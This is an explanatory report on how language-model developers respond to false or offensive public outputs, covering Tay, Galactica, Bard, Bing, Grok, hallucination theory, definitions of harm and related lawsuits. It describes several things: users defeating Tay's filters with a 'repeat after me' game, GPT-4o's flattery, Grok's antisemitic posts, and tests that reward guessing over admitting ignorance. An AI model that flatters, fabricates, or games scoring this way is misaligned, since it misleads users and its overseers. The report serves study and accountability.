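# False and harmful outputs in public: how developers of language models respond, and how they should

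## What happens when a language model embarrasses its developer in public?

A language model is a computer program that produces text in response to a prompt, the text a user enters. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are built on language models. Sometimes a chatbot produces something false, offensive or dangerous where the public can see it. Screenshots spread, and reporters ask the company for comment. The best-known early case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that praised Hitler on Twitter within a day of its launch in March 2016. Since 2022, Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have all had such cases.

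A model's developer is the organisation that trained it, and its deployer is the organisation that puts it in front of users. In the famous cases they are usually the same company. An output is whatever the model produces in answer to a prompt. Volunteers and researchers collect bad outputs and other AI failures in incident databases, mostly from news articles. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied one of the largest, the AI Incident Database. The database's editors count as an incident any event in which someone alleges that an AI system harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. An event can therefore enter the database before anyone has shown that harm occurred.

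### How a model comes to write fluent falsehoods

A language model handles text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece based on the text so far. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. It doesn't look anything up unless the developer has attached a search tool.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it gives high probability to a vast body of existing text. Post-training then adjusts the model towards giving useful and polite answers, often using ratings from people or other models. The model reproduces grammar, tone and the usual form of a date or citation very well because they occur millions of times in the pretraining text, whereas one person's birthday may occur once or never.

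A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination, and birthdays are the standard illustration. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

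Their explanation starts from an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can serve as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also write badly. In simplified notation,

g ≥ 2c − V/E − δ

Here g is the probability that the model generates an error, and c is its error rate at telling valid statements from random errors in a test set with equal numbers of each. V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text. With birthdays the subtracted terms are small, since each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one, and pretraining tends to keep δ low. But c is large, because no pattern connects a name to a date. For people whose birthdays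 the training text never gives, c can approach one half, the error rate of random guessing, and g then approaches one. A rule of thumb from the theory is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

The theorem does not make hallucination logically necessary. A program that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, though it is a useless model of language. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training doesn't teach models to admit ignorance more often because of the tests that developers compete on. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits ignorance. Rarity is also not the only reason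 models get facts wrong. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), in a review of earlier research, adds that a false continuation can become more probable than the true one when the training text expresses the true fact inconsistently.

Language models produce offensive outputs because their training text contains plenty of abuse and they tend to match the user's tone.

A language model picks each piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless output one time and an appalling one the next. A developer therefore cannot check everything a model will write before release, as a publisher can proofread a book. It can estimate a failure rate, the share of outputs that are bad in some stated way, and try to reduce it. With millions of users, even a very low failure rate means that some will get a bad output and can post a screenshot of it.

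### Model, demo and product

Much of the argument after a bad output is about whether the company was offering a model, a demo or a product. A model is the trained system itself, apart from any service built on it. A demo is a public trial meant to show what the model can do. A product is something the company offers for people to rely on.

Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, in November 2022. After researchers criticized its outputs, Meta closed the public demo but left the model available to researchers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, defended Galactica as a demo and not a finished product, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). Three months earlier, Meta had required users of another demo, the chatbot BlenderBot 3, to be over 18, to accept that the bot could make untrue or offensive statements, and to agree not to provoke such statements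 on purpose (Meta, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022).

Terms like these give users fair warning. They do less for everyone else, since a screenshot of an antisemitic reply doesn't show what the user agreed to beforehand. The company also chooses the label, and some releases fall between the categories. In February 2023 Microsoft called its new Bing chatbot a "limited preview" while people in more than 169 countries were trying it.

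### Three routes to publicity

Sometimes the developer itself publishes the bad output. Google's first advertisement for its chatbot Bard, in February 2023, included an answer crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had taken such a picture in 2004. Olson (2023) reported in *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* that social media users quickly pointed out that Google could have checked the answer with its own search engine. Errors in launch material are the hardest to excuse because the company chose the example and had time to check it.

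Embarrassing outputs also come up in ordinary use. Vice reported that people who tried Galactica on scientific topics got citations that named real authors but led to papers and code repositories that did not exist. Users can get such outputs without trying to provoke them, so others have probably met the same fault without noticing it.

The remaining route is for a user to deliberately provoke the model into failing and publish the result. Such an output is good evidence of what a model can be made to produce, but not of what most users will see. Companies use this point in their defense. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the chatbot's first week, Microsoft conceded that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could "be prompted/provoked" into an unintended tone, but added that most users would never run into it.

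In practice, use and provocation overlap. A journalist who chats with a bot for two hours to see what happens is doing some of both. Tay wasn't quite a pure case of provocation either, though people usually describe it as one.

### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016, on Twitter and other messaging services. The bot imitated the slang of an American girl of about 19. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), its engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and on lines written by comedians. Unlike most later chatbots, which do not change between releases, Tay was meant to keep learning from the people who talked to it. What users taught it could therefore appear in its replies to strangers.

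A few hours after the launch, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. They mainly used a game called "repeat after me". BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes one user who tried to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay and was refused. The user then typed "repeat after me", and Tay echoed what came next. Another feature circled a face in a photograph and put a caption over it, and users sent in pictures of Hitler. Tay had some filters for vulgarity, Microsoft sources told BuzzFeed News, but the "repeat after me" game bypassed them.

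Tay also produced offensive tweets that did not simply repeat users' words. When a user asked, apparently in good faith, whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied, "Ricky Gervais learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism." IEEE Spectrum attributes this reply to what Tay had absorbed from trolls. Tay posted more than 95,000 tweets in 16 hours. IEEE Spectrum calls the share of abusive ones "troubling" but gives no figure, so Tay's failure rate remains unknown.

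Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, and took the bot, Tay, offline within a day. In its first statement, which Fortune (2016) printed on 24 March, the company called Tay a machine learning project, acknowledged that some of the bot's responses were inappropriate, and ended with "We're making some adjustments."

Microsoft gave a fuller response on Friday 25 March in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Peter Lee, the head of the company's research arm, wrote that Microsoft was "deeply sorry". He said that the team had built filters, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot, but that some users had then exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack. He admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack" and took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". He said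 Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent.

Microsoft's apology was fairly frank by corporate standards, and it won some credit. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson (2016) thought that Microsoft should have known better, given the state of the art, but had taken responsibility for its mistake.

The post still left out a good deal. Lee never said what the oversight was, as *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) pointed out, and he did not mention the "repeat after me" game or the hours of deletions. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) notes that his account also leaves unclear whether the developers knew of the vulnerability before release, how closely anyone was watching the bot, and whether Microsoft pulled it because of the tweets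 or because of the outcry over them. The answers matter because missing a flaw is a different problem from knowing about it and launching anyway.

Miller and colleagues call it reckless to release software that learns from the public without a clear sense of how it may develop. They argue that human monitoring in the first 24 hours would have kept every offensive tweet from public view. That seems too strong, because Tay was posting about 100 tweets a minute and no small team could have approved each one, although Microsoft could have slowed the bot down or held back doubtful replies. But their broader point still holds that developers can expect some people to try to teach a system offensive things, even if they cannot predict what it will learn.

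Lee had attributed Microsoft's confidence partly to the success of XiaoIce, the company's similar chatbot in China. Vanian noted that XiaoIce had learned from a heavily censored internet. Its good behaviour there was therefore weak evidence of how a similar chatbot would behave on Twitter.

On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. The bot tweeted about smoking cannabis and repeatedly posted the same message before going offline permanently. Its successor, Zo, which Microsoft released that December, cut off conversations about politics and religion.

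### The main cases since

The table lists the cases that come up most often in later debate and each company's first public response. Several companies changed their approach afterwards.

| Date | System | Output | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | Antisemitic tropes; denial that Donald Trump lost the 2020 election | Kept the demo running and pointed to its earlier warnings |
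| November 2022 | Galactica (Meta) | Invented scientific citations | "Paused" the demo |
| February 2023 | Bard (Google) | False claim about a space telescope, in an advertisement | Said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing |
| February 2023 | Bing chatbot (Microsoft) | Hostile and unsettling replies in long conversations | Blamed very long sessions, then capped their length |
| February 2024 | Gemini images (Google) | Historically false pictures, such as Black soldiers in Nazi-era German uniform | Acknowledged inaccuracies, then paused images of people |
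| May 2024 | AI Overviews (Google) | Search summaries advising glue on pizza and a daily rock to eat | Called the examples uncommon and unrepresentative |
| April 2025 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Extreme flattery, including praise for harmful decisions | Admitted the fault and restored the earlier version |
| May 2025 | Grok (xAI) | Remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions | Blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions |
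| July 2025 | Grok (xAI) | Antisemitic posts and praise of Hitler | Said it was removing the posts |
| January 2026 | Grok (xAI) | Sexualised images of real people, including minors | Sent reporters an automated reply attacking the press |

### Two decisions

Every company in the table had to decide what to do with the system and what to say about it. A company can leave the system alone, restrict it, go back to an earlier version (a rollback), or take it down. Its public response can range from silence or denial to a full post-incident account, a published explanation of what went wrong, why, and what will change.

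A developer can defend a model whether or not it withdraws it. Meta left BlenderBot 3 running and withdrew Galactica three months later, but defended both as worthwhile research. In *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'*, Meyer (2022) contrasted Meta's decision to keep BlenderBot 3 running with Microsoft's quick withdrawal of Tay, and found Meta's position fair enough for a demo.

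The decisions also happen at different times. A company may have to act on the system within hours, before its engineers know the cause, but it can't give a useful explanation until they find it. In the meantime, the company will usually say something. Richards and colleagues report that, to count as a response in the AI Incident Database, a statement only has to acknowledge the incident directly and publicly; it doesn't have to give the causes or the remedy. Both of Microsoft's statements on Tay would qualify, though only Lee's post admitted that the company itself had made a mistake.

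## Why was Galactica taken down, and was that right?

Meta opened its Galactica demo on Tuesday 15 November 2022 and closed it early on Thursday 17 November. Most accounts say the demo lasted three days, but it was nearer two. About eight people at Papers with Code had built the model. Meta had bought Papers with Code, a website that links research papers to the software behind them, in 2019.

Both sides in the argument that followed agreed that Galactica made things up and that Meta had warned users it might. They disagreed about how much this mattered in a tool for scientists, and about who was to blame for the outcry.

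### What Meta claimed

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) presented Galactica as a remedy for information overload. They trained it on 106 billion tokens, or pieces of text. About 83% came from 48 million research papers, and most of the rest from code, reference works and scientific databases. They argued that a search engine only points people to documents, while a language model could combine what the documents contain and write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes by itself.

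Meta designed Galactica partly to cite papers. The training text had special markers around references, so a user could type the opening marker and have the model fill in a title and an author. The model generated the title like any other text instead of choosing from a list of real papers, so it could produce a plausible title that belonged to no paper.

In the team's tests, the largest version could name the paper that introduced a given concept 51.9% of the time for machine-learning concepts and 69.1% for others. When asked to fill in a missing reference in a passage from a real paper, it gave the original 36.6% of the time. The search systems used for comparison did much worse (at best 30.9%, 17.3% and 8.2%), so this was a good research result. Some of the mismatches may also have been real papers that would have done just as well. But a scientist who relied on Galactica for references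 would have got many wrong ones.

Taylor and colleagues reported these numbers openly but were less direct about what the numbers meant for users. Their limitations section covers gaps in the training text, a bias towards popular papers and weak general knowledge, among other things, but has no entry for false statements. They mention hallucination as a known risk when they review earlier research, and under future work they call a way of verifying outputs "critical for production applications". The model card, Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, is an information sheet that comes with the download. It warns much more plainly that the model is "often prone to hallucination", especially on less cited topics, and that training on good academic text does not prevent this.

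Meta was more confident in its launch announcement, telling the public that Galactica could summarize papers, solve maths problems, write encyclopedia articles and annotate proteins. Yann LeCun promised in a tweet the same day that it would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything", as quoted by the statistician Andrew Gelman in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism*. The team's own citation tests did not support the promise of relevant references.

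The demo's website warned users, in capitals, never to follow a language model's advice without verification, according to The News International's *Critics reject Meta-trained AI made to make scientific research easier*. Every output also came with a line of small print about hallucination, AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science* reports. So Meta was advertising a list of scientific tasks while telling people not to trust the results. The biologist Carl Bergstrom thought this was the root of the problem. In a news report that World Culture Pictorial reposted, he said Meta had presented the demo as a place to get facts, when it behaved more like a game of autocomplete.

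### What users got

Complaints began within hours. Michael Black, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, asked Galactica about subjects he knew and found the answers wrong or biased every time. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, read what it wrote about him. Janelle Shane tested a copy of the model for her blog, AI Weirdness, after the demo closed. The best-known joke, about bears in space, appears in Futurism's *Language Moron*.

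| Subject of the prompt | Output | What was wrong | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a 3D figure of a clothed person from one image or video | A paper and code repository by Albert Pumarola, a real Meta researcher | Neither existed | AI Business |
| Gary Marcus | A Wikipedia-style article | Marcus put the false share at 85% | The Decoder |
| Highest power of a room-temperature microwave laser | About 11 watts | About a billion times too high | AI Weirdness |
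| Number of spacecraft flybys of Pluto | 17 | There has been one | AI Weirdness |
| Bears in space | A Soviet bear named Bars aboard Sputnik 2 | The animal aboard was a dog, Laika | Futurism |
| Largest nuclear reactor made of cheese | A 160-megawatt unit in France | No such reactor exists | AI Weirdness |

The prompts about bears and cheese assume something false, and the model answered as if it were true. Defenders of Galactica said such prompts were misuse. Shane disagreed, because anyone searching for something has to name it, and a tool that claims to find it whether or not it exists is a bad search tool. Even if those prompts were misuse, the other four are ordinary requests of the kind Meta had invited.

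Shane used the version of Galactica with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while the largest version had 120 billion. Her version scored 45.5% on the citation test and the largest scored 69.1%, so the largest would probably have done better on her questions too. But she thought her results were fairly typical of what other people were posting.

Some of Galactica's errors were subtle enough that a student could easily have missed them. Two researchers, Snoswell and Burgess, wrote in The Conversation that when they asked it to explain concepts from their own fields, it used the right vocabulary but got the details wrong, for instance by mixing up related algorithms.

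Ross Taylor, who led the project, later gave a partly technical explanation for the invented references. He told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the team had raised the demo's temperature, the setting for how random the model's choices are, to 0.7. This improved the prose but made the citations less accurate. If Taylor is right, the model could cite more accurately than it did in the demo, but the team had traded accuracy for fluency in a tool for scientists, where accuracy matters more.

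The demo also failed to answer some legitimate queries. Vice reported that Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, got no results for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", probably because of automatic filters. Taylor told Lambert that the team had used a block list and that its false positives caused a separate backlash.

### Who closed the demo?

Papers with Code announced the closure in a tweet, which *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reproduces. The team thanked people for trying Galactica and for their feedback, said it had "paused the demo for now", and offered the models to researchers. The team gave no reason for the pause and did not mention false outputs. LeCun, by contrast, tweeted, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

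The people involved have since given somewhat different accounts of why the demo was taken down. LeCun wrote in the comments under Gelman's post that the reaction had left the team "so distraught" that they took it down themselves. He said that neither Meta's public relations staff nor the managers of its research lab made the decision. A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that Meta had acted to make sure "people were not misled into using it". Both accounts could be true, but Taylor told Lambert that he wasn't sure he could discuss the matter and that the true reasons would astonish people.

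The public still doesn't have the full explanation. It would be useful to know whether the team withdrew the demo to protect users or to escape abuse, because only the first decision would depend on how bad the outputs were.

### The critics' case

Black expected some of Galactica's false text to end up in real submissions, where reviewers would struggle to spot it because it was grammatical and looked like science. He also expected real researchers to be cited for papers they had never written, and later papers to copy those citations. He told his followers that a warning about hallucination was not enough. This seems right as far as it goes, because a warning on the website doesn't appear in text copied from the demo.

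Marcus went further and called Galactica a possible "tipping point" for misinformation. Snoswell and Burgess objected more narrowly that if only an expert can tell whether an explanation is correct, the tool is no use for explaining things to anyone else. They thought it was at best a fancy autocomplete for people who already knew the subject. Their objection doesn't depend on any forecast about misinformation.

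The linguist Emily Bender objected to the whole idea, arguing that a language model has information only about how words are distributed in its training text, and no access to truth. That is a reason to expect errors, but we can't infer from it how frequent they will be, and Galactica got many things right. In one of the team's tests, it wrote 68.2% of 434 equations correctly, compared with 49.0% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

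The critics' case is weak on evidence of damage. They showed false outputs and explained how these could pollute the literature, but they did not show that anyone had relied on one.

### LeCun's defence

According to Andrew Ng in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, LeCun emphasized that people had long worried about the misuse of language models but that it largely hadn't happened. The Decoder similarly noted at the time that commentators had predicted a glut of fake news when OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, but that none had appeared, even though comparable models had since become free to download. Closing one demo would also do little, since researchers might turn to general models that were even less accurate about science.

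LeCun also thought that critics had misunderstood what Galactica was for. He compared it to a driving assistant and, in a comment under Gelman's post, to a "super predictive keyboard" that suggests what an author might type next, while the author remains responsible for the paper. Critics had prompted it with "the benefits of antisemitism" or "eating crushed glass" and been horrified by the results. LeCun likened their reaction to banning kitchen knives because people can stab with them. He added that most of the critics had never tried Galactica.

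Gelman replied that Meta couldn't invite people to find weaknesses and then object when they did. LeCun had described the demo as a chance for people to "try it out, find weaknesses, and give feedback", and someone who enters a prompt about antisemitism and reports the output has done that. Gelman also noted that a predictive keyboard is much more modest than the paper-writing machine in LeCun's launch tweet. But like LeCun, he regretted the closure and disliked the way people on Twitter piled on.

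The charge of misuse is partly fair for the crushed-glass prompts, but not at all for Black's, because he asked a research question in his own field and got a paper that didn't exist. The comparison to a driving assistant is a better argument, but it assumes that users can notice errors as easily as a driver can see the car leaving the road. That is roughly true of citations, because anyone can look up a title in a minute, but readers have no such easy way to spot a subtly wrong account of an algorithm.

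Galactica was public for only two days, too short a time for a false paragraph to get through peer review, so the lack of damage is weak evidence that it was safe. The longer record of GPT-3 and similar models is better evidence, though none of them was aimed at scientists.

### Ng's view, and a verdict

Ng, a computer scientist who runs an online AI school, thought both sides had a point. He admired the research and saw exciting uses for the model, but also a risk of large-scale fakery. He would have preferred Meta to assess the benefits and harms more thoroughly before opening the demo, perhaps through trials with limited access. He thought it reasonable to hold a large company with Meta's history to a higher standard. Stability AI, then a little-known firm, had met little criticism for releasing an image generator with few safeguards. Ng praised the team for withdrawing Galactica quickly,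 but admitted he didn't know whether such a tool would do more good than harm.

Taylor has since conceded much of this. In a comment that Willison (2023) reprinted, he wrote that the team was overstretched and "lost situational awareness" when it released a base model (one with no post-training) without checks. The team had assumed that four disclaimers and good faith would be enough, and Taylor wrote that they "should have known better."

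He told Lambert that they had hurried because they wanted to be first, had perhaps a twentieth of OpenAI's staff, and expected a demo to show them quickly what scientists ask. They knew the demo might be premature. A trial with a few hundred invited scientists would have given them many of the same prompts, from users better able to catch the errors.

On balance the withdrawal looks defensible and the launch does not. Galactica was failing at a job that Meta had advertised, and some of its failures were of a kind that its intended users could not easily detect. Meta could also have kept the demo up under a humbler description, or turned the temperature down, and it isn't obvious that either would have been worse. (The general choice between withdrawing, restricting and leaving a system running comes later.)

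### Why did BlenderBot 3 stay up?

Three months earlier, Meta had left BlenderBot 3 running after similar criticism, although the chatbot's antisemitic and election-denying statements seem worse than a made-up citation.

Meta pointed to its warnings and also said that it needed public conversations to find and fix such faults. According to Fortune (2023), it said that feedback from each of the two releases would improve later ones. But the need for feedback would also have justified keeping Galactica up, since Taylor's team wanted users' prompts for much the same purpose.

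A better reason for treating the two demos differently is that they had different purposes. BlenderBot 3 was for chat, and few people would cite a chatbot's opinion of an election. Meta offered Galactica as a research aid, so a believable falsehood was a failure at its main task. But Meta doesn't seem to have used this reason. If LeCun's account is right, a tired team decided on its own to take Galactica down, and we can infer little about any company policy from the contrast.

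### ChatGPT, two weeks later

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Like Galactica, it produced confident falsehoods, but within two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. LeCun later complained that people had greeted it like the "second coming of the messiah" (Nolan, *ChatGPT was treated like the 'second coming of the messiah'*). Pineau told VentureBeat that Galactica had hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training text. The team's paper offers modest support for this. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, Galactica chose correctly 26% of the time, against 21% and 19% for two general models. The comparison did not include ChatGPT, however, and the team themselves called 26% low.

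The comparison does help LeCun in one respect. If the public would accept ChatGPT, then hallucination alone can't explain why Galactica lasted two days.

OpenAI and Meta both published warnings with their models, but they promised different things. OpenAI admitted in its announcement, which Neuron Makers quotes, that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". It was offering a chatbot for general conversation, so an error about lasers did not contradict its main claim. Meta had said that Galactica could "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge", and every wrong answer about science counted against that. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, objected to the word "reason" in particular, because it has no strict definition and researchers can stretch it to cover whatever a model does.

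Shane wrote that Galactica had the usual flaws of language models, and that the problem was that Meta had promoted it as a model that worked. Pineau partly agreed. She told VentureBeat that the gap between expectations and the state of the research had been too big, and that Meta had "probably misjudged" it. But she also called the launch "low-key" and said that people had "suddenly" come to expect a product, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's tweet about papers with formulas and everything.

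Still, the whole difference can't be attributed to the launch claims, because too much else differed. Taylor credits ChatGPT's chat interface with a big part of its success. He also thinks that no large technology company could have started the boom, given what people then thought of Meta in particular. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to "challenge incorrect premises", so it might have objected to a prompt about a cheese reactor, whereas a base model like Galactica just continues the text. Taylor doubts that such training would have saved Galactica. He may be right about the public mood, but the training would probably have prevented some of the outputs that people shared in screenshots.

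ChatGPT's success doesn't show that Galactica's critics were wrong, either. Its hundred million users are evidence that people found it useful or entertaining, but not of how its errors affected them. Some of Galactica's critics were consistent and criticized ChatGPT too. In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to*, Marcus recalls telling a journalist in December 2022 that ChatGPT was "still not reliable" and "still hallucinates".

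### What remained unsettled

The two sides never agreed on what would count as harm. Black thought an invented paper under a real researcher's name was already dangerous because it might spread, while LeCun wanted to see some damage before calling it harmful. Neither said whether the harm begins when the model writes the falsehood, when someone believes it, or only when it is published.

They also argued without knowing how often the demo failed. Critics posted the outputs that alarmed or amused them, and Taylor complained that journalists had queried the model outside its domain. The best evidence would have been a random sample of the demo's prompts and outputs, graded by people who knew the subjects. Marcus's 85% figure covers only one article, and the citation tests measured the model under conditions the team chose, not in public use.

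It is also unclear how much harm the withdrawal prevented. Anyone could still download the model, which remains on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, so someone who wanted to mass-produce fake papers could carry on. The closure protected casual visitors who might have believed what they read, which fits Pineau's stated reason better than it fits the fear of organised fraud.

People also disagreed about the tone of the criticism. Ng asked for less vitriol towards researchers who were doing their best, and LeCun said he had spoken up because critics were accusing his colleagues of bad intentions. Gelman thought that scientists who publish something have to put up with criticism of it. The quarrel affected how Meta released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023. Researchers had to fill in a form to get it, and when asked why, LeCun said that after Galactica people "threw vitriol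 at our face". A week later someone posted a download link for Llama on 4chan.

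## When does a bad output become a harm?

Michael Black and Yann LeCun disagreed about whether Galactica's invented papers were harmful because Black was looking at the false output and LeCun at whether it had injured anyone. For a false statement to injure someone, that person usually has to see it, believe it, act on it and end up worse off. Most false outputs probably do no harm, because the reader notices the mistake or never acts on it.

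### Harm, incident and hazard

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as a setback to someone's interests. A person's interests are the things they have a stake in, such as their health, money, reputation or privacy. Passing offence doesn't normally count as harm. Feinberg added that the law should address only setbacks that also wrong the person. A chatbot that correctly reports a politician's fraud conviction sets back the politician's interests but does not ordinarily wrong the politician.

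The usual way to tell whether an output set someone back is to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. If a patient was going to mix two drugs anyway, a chatbot's approval did not make them worse off by this test.

The organisations that record AI failures use lists of harms instead. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the definitions of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

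- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so it classifies near misses as hazards. In the AI Incident Database, an alleged near miss qualifies as an incident. If a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose and a nurse caught it, the event would be a hazard under the OECD's definition but an incident in the database, so counts from the two can't be compared directly.

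The OECD's definition requires actual harm, but its public monitor relies on news reports, in which the harm is often still disputed. Its entry on one defamation suit, *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026), describes content that Google's systems "allegedly" generated.

Perset and Aranda clarify that AI incidents include harm from deliberate misuse, so an output that a user provoked can still qualify. They also count financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property. Read literally, this could make a developer's own embarrassment an AI incident.

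### One false sentence in three places

Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. Suppose a model writes, "Ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin," and the sentence appears in a demo with a clear warning label, at the top of a search page, and in a pharmacy's customer chatbot. The numbers below are invented.

| | Labelled demo | Search result | Pharmacy chatbot |
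|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who believe it | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Share of believers who act on it | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Share of those who bleed as a result | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Expected injuries | 0.5 | 25 | 200 |

The expected number of injuries is the number of readers multiplied by the three shares. For the pharmacy chatbot that is 10,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 200, or 400 times the figure for the demo, although both give the same sentence. The difference comes partly from trust and partly from who is asking, since people who ask a pharmacy about warfarin are often taking it, while many visitors to a demo are just trying it out.

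The ranking changes with the size of the audience. If a million people saw the search result and 5,000 saw the pharmacy chatbot's answer, we would expect about 2,500 injuries from the search result and 100 from the chatbot. The chatbot's answer would still be more dangerous for each reader.

A warning mainly affects the second row. If a new label halved belief in the pharmacy chatbot's answer, it would still injure 100 of its 10,000 readers, four times as many as the unlabeled search result. Developers rarely know the real shares, which are hard to measure because people who act on bad advice at home don't usually report back.

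### Three classes of bad output

The drug example belongs to the first class, harm through reliance, in which the reader trusts the output and is harmed as a result. If his account is right, a Florida pastor who sued OpenAI was harmed this way. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lung.

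In the second class, the output itself does the harm, and the victim is usually its subject rather than its reader, and may never have used the system. Examples are defamatory statements and sexual images of real people, such as the images Grok produced in January 2026. A sexual image can humiliate its subject even when every viewer knows it is fake, but a defamatory statement does little damage to a reputation if nobody believes it.

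The third class is embarrassment that hurts only the developer. The standard example is Google's February 2023 advertisement for Bard, which included a false claim about a space telescope. It is hard to think of anyone who could have been harmed by acting on that claim. On 8 February, when the mistake became widely known, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8%, reducing its market value by about $100 billion.

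Alphabet's shareholders lost money, so on Feinberg's definition this was a setback to their interests. They lost it because investors had revised their opinion of Google's chances against Microsoft, which had presented its new Bing chatbot the day before, and not because they themselves believed something false about a telescope. A disappointing Google event in Paris on the day of the loss probably contributed too. The $100 billion is therefore a poor measure of how harmful the output was, since a wrong answer about warfarin might injure a patient without affecting a share price.

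Developers have a commercial reason to care about embarrassing outputs, but the public has much less reason to care unless the same fault could produce something worse.

### What the courts have had to decide

The three classes overlap in practice, and the legal cases show where. Some turn on what a reader believed, and others barely consider it.

| Case | Output | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
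| Moffatt v. Air Canada | A discount policy that did not exist | Customer won, February 2024 |
| Walters v. OpenAI | False accusation of embezzlement | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
| noyb complaint, Norway | False claim that a man had murdered his children | No known decision |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | False claim of a government lawsuit | Returned to a state court, January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Conversations about suicide with a 16-year-old | No known ruling on liability |
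| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | False links to scams | Injunction, May 2026; Google said it would appeal |
| Starbuck v. Google | False accusations of sexual assault and other crimes | Judge refused to dismiss the case, July 2026 |

### Did anyone rely on it?

Moffatt is the simplest case because the chatbot gave false information, the user relied on it, and he lost money as a result. Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's chatbot after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). He bought the ticket, and the airline then refused the discount because it had no such policy.

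Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, called the argument "remarkable" and wrote that it amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity". He treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The award was small, about 812 Canadian dollars including interest and fees. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a language model, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that.

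Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, lost his defamation suit over a ChatGPT output partly because nobody had believed it. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise another lawsuit, and the summary falsely accused Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The journalist checked the claim, found it was false and never published it. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) describes two tests that Google drew from the Georgia ruling, both of which Walters failed. One is whether the context would have misled a reasonable reader, and the other is whether the actual reader believed the statement.

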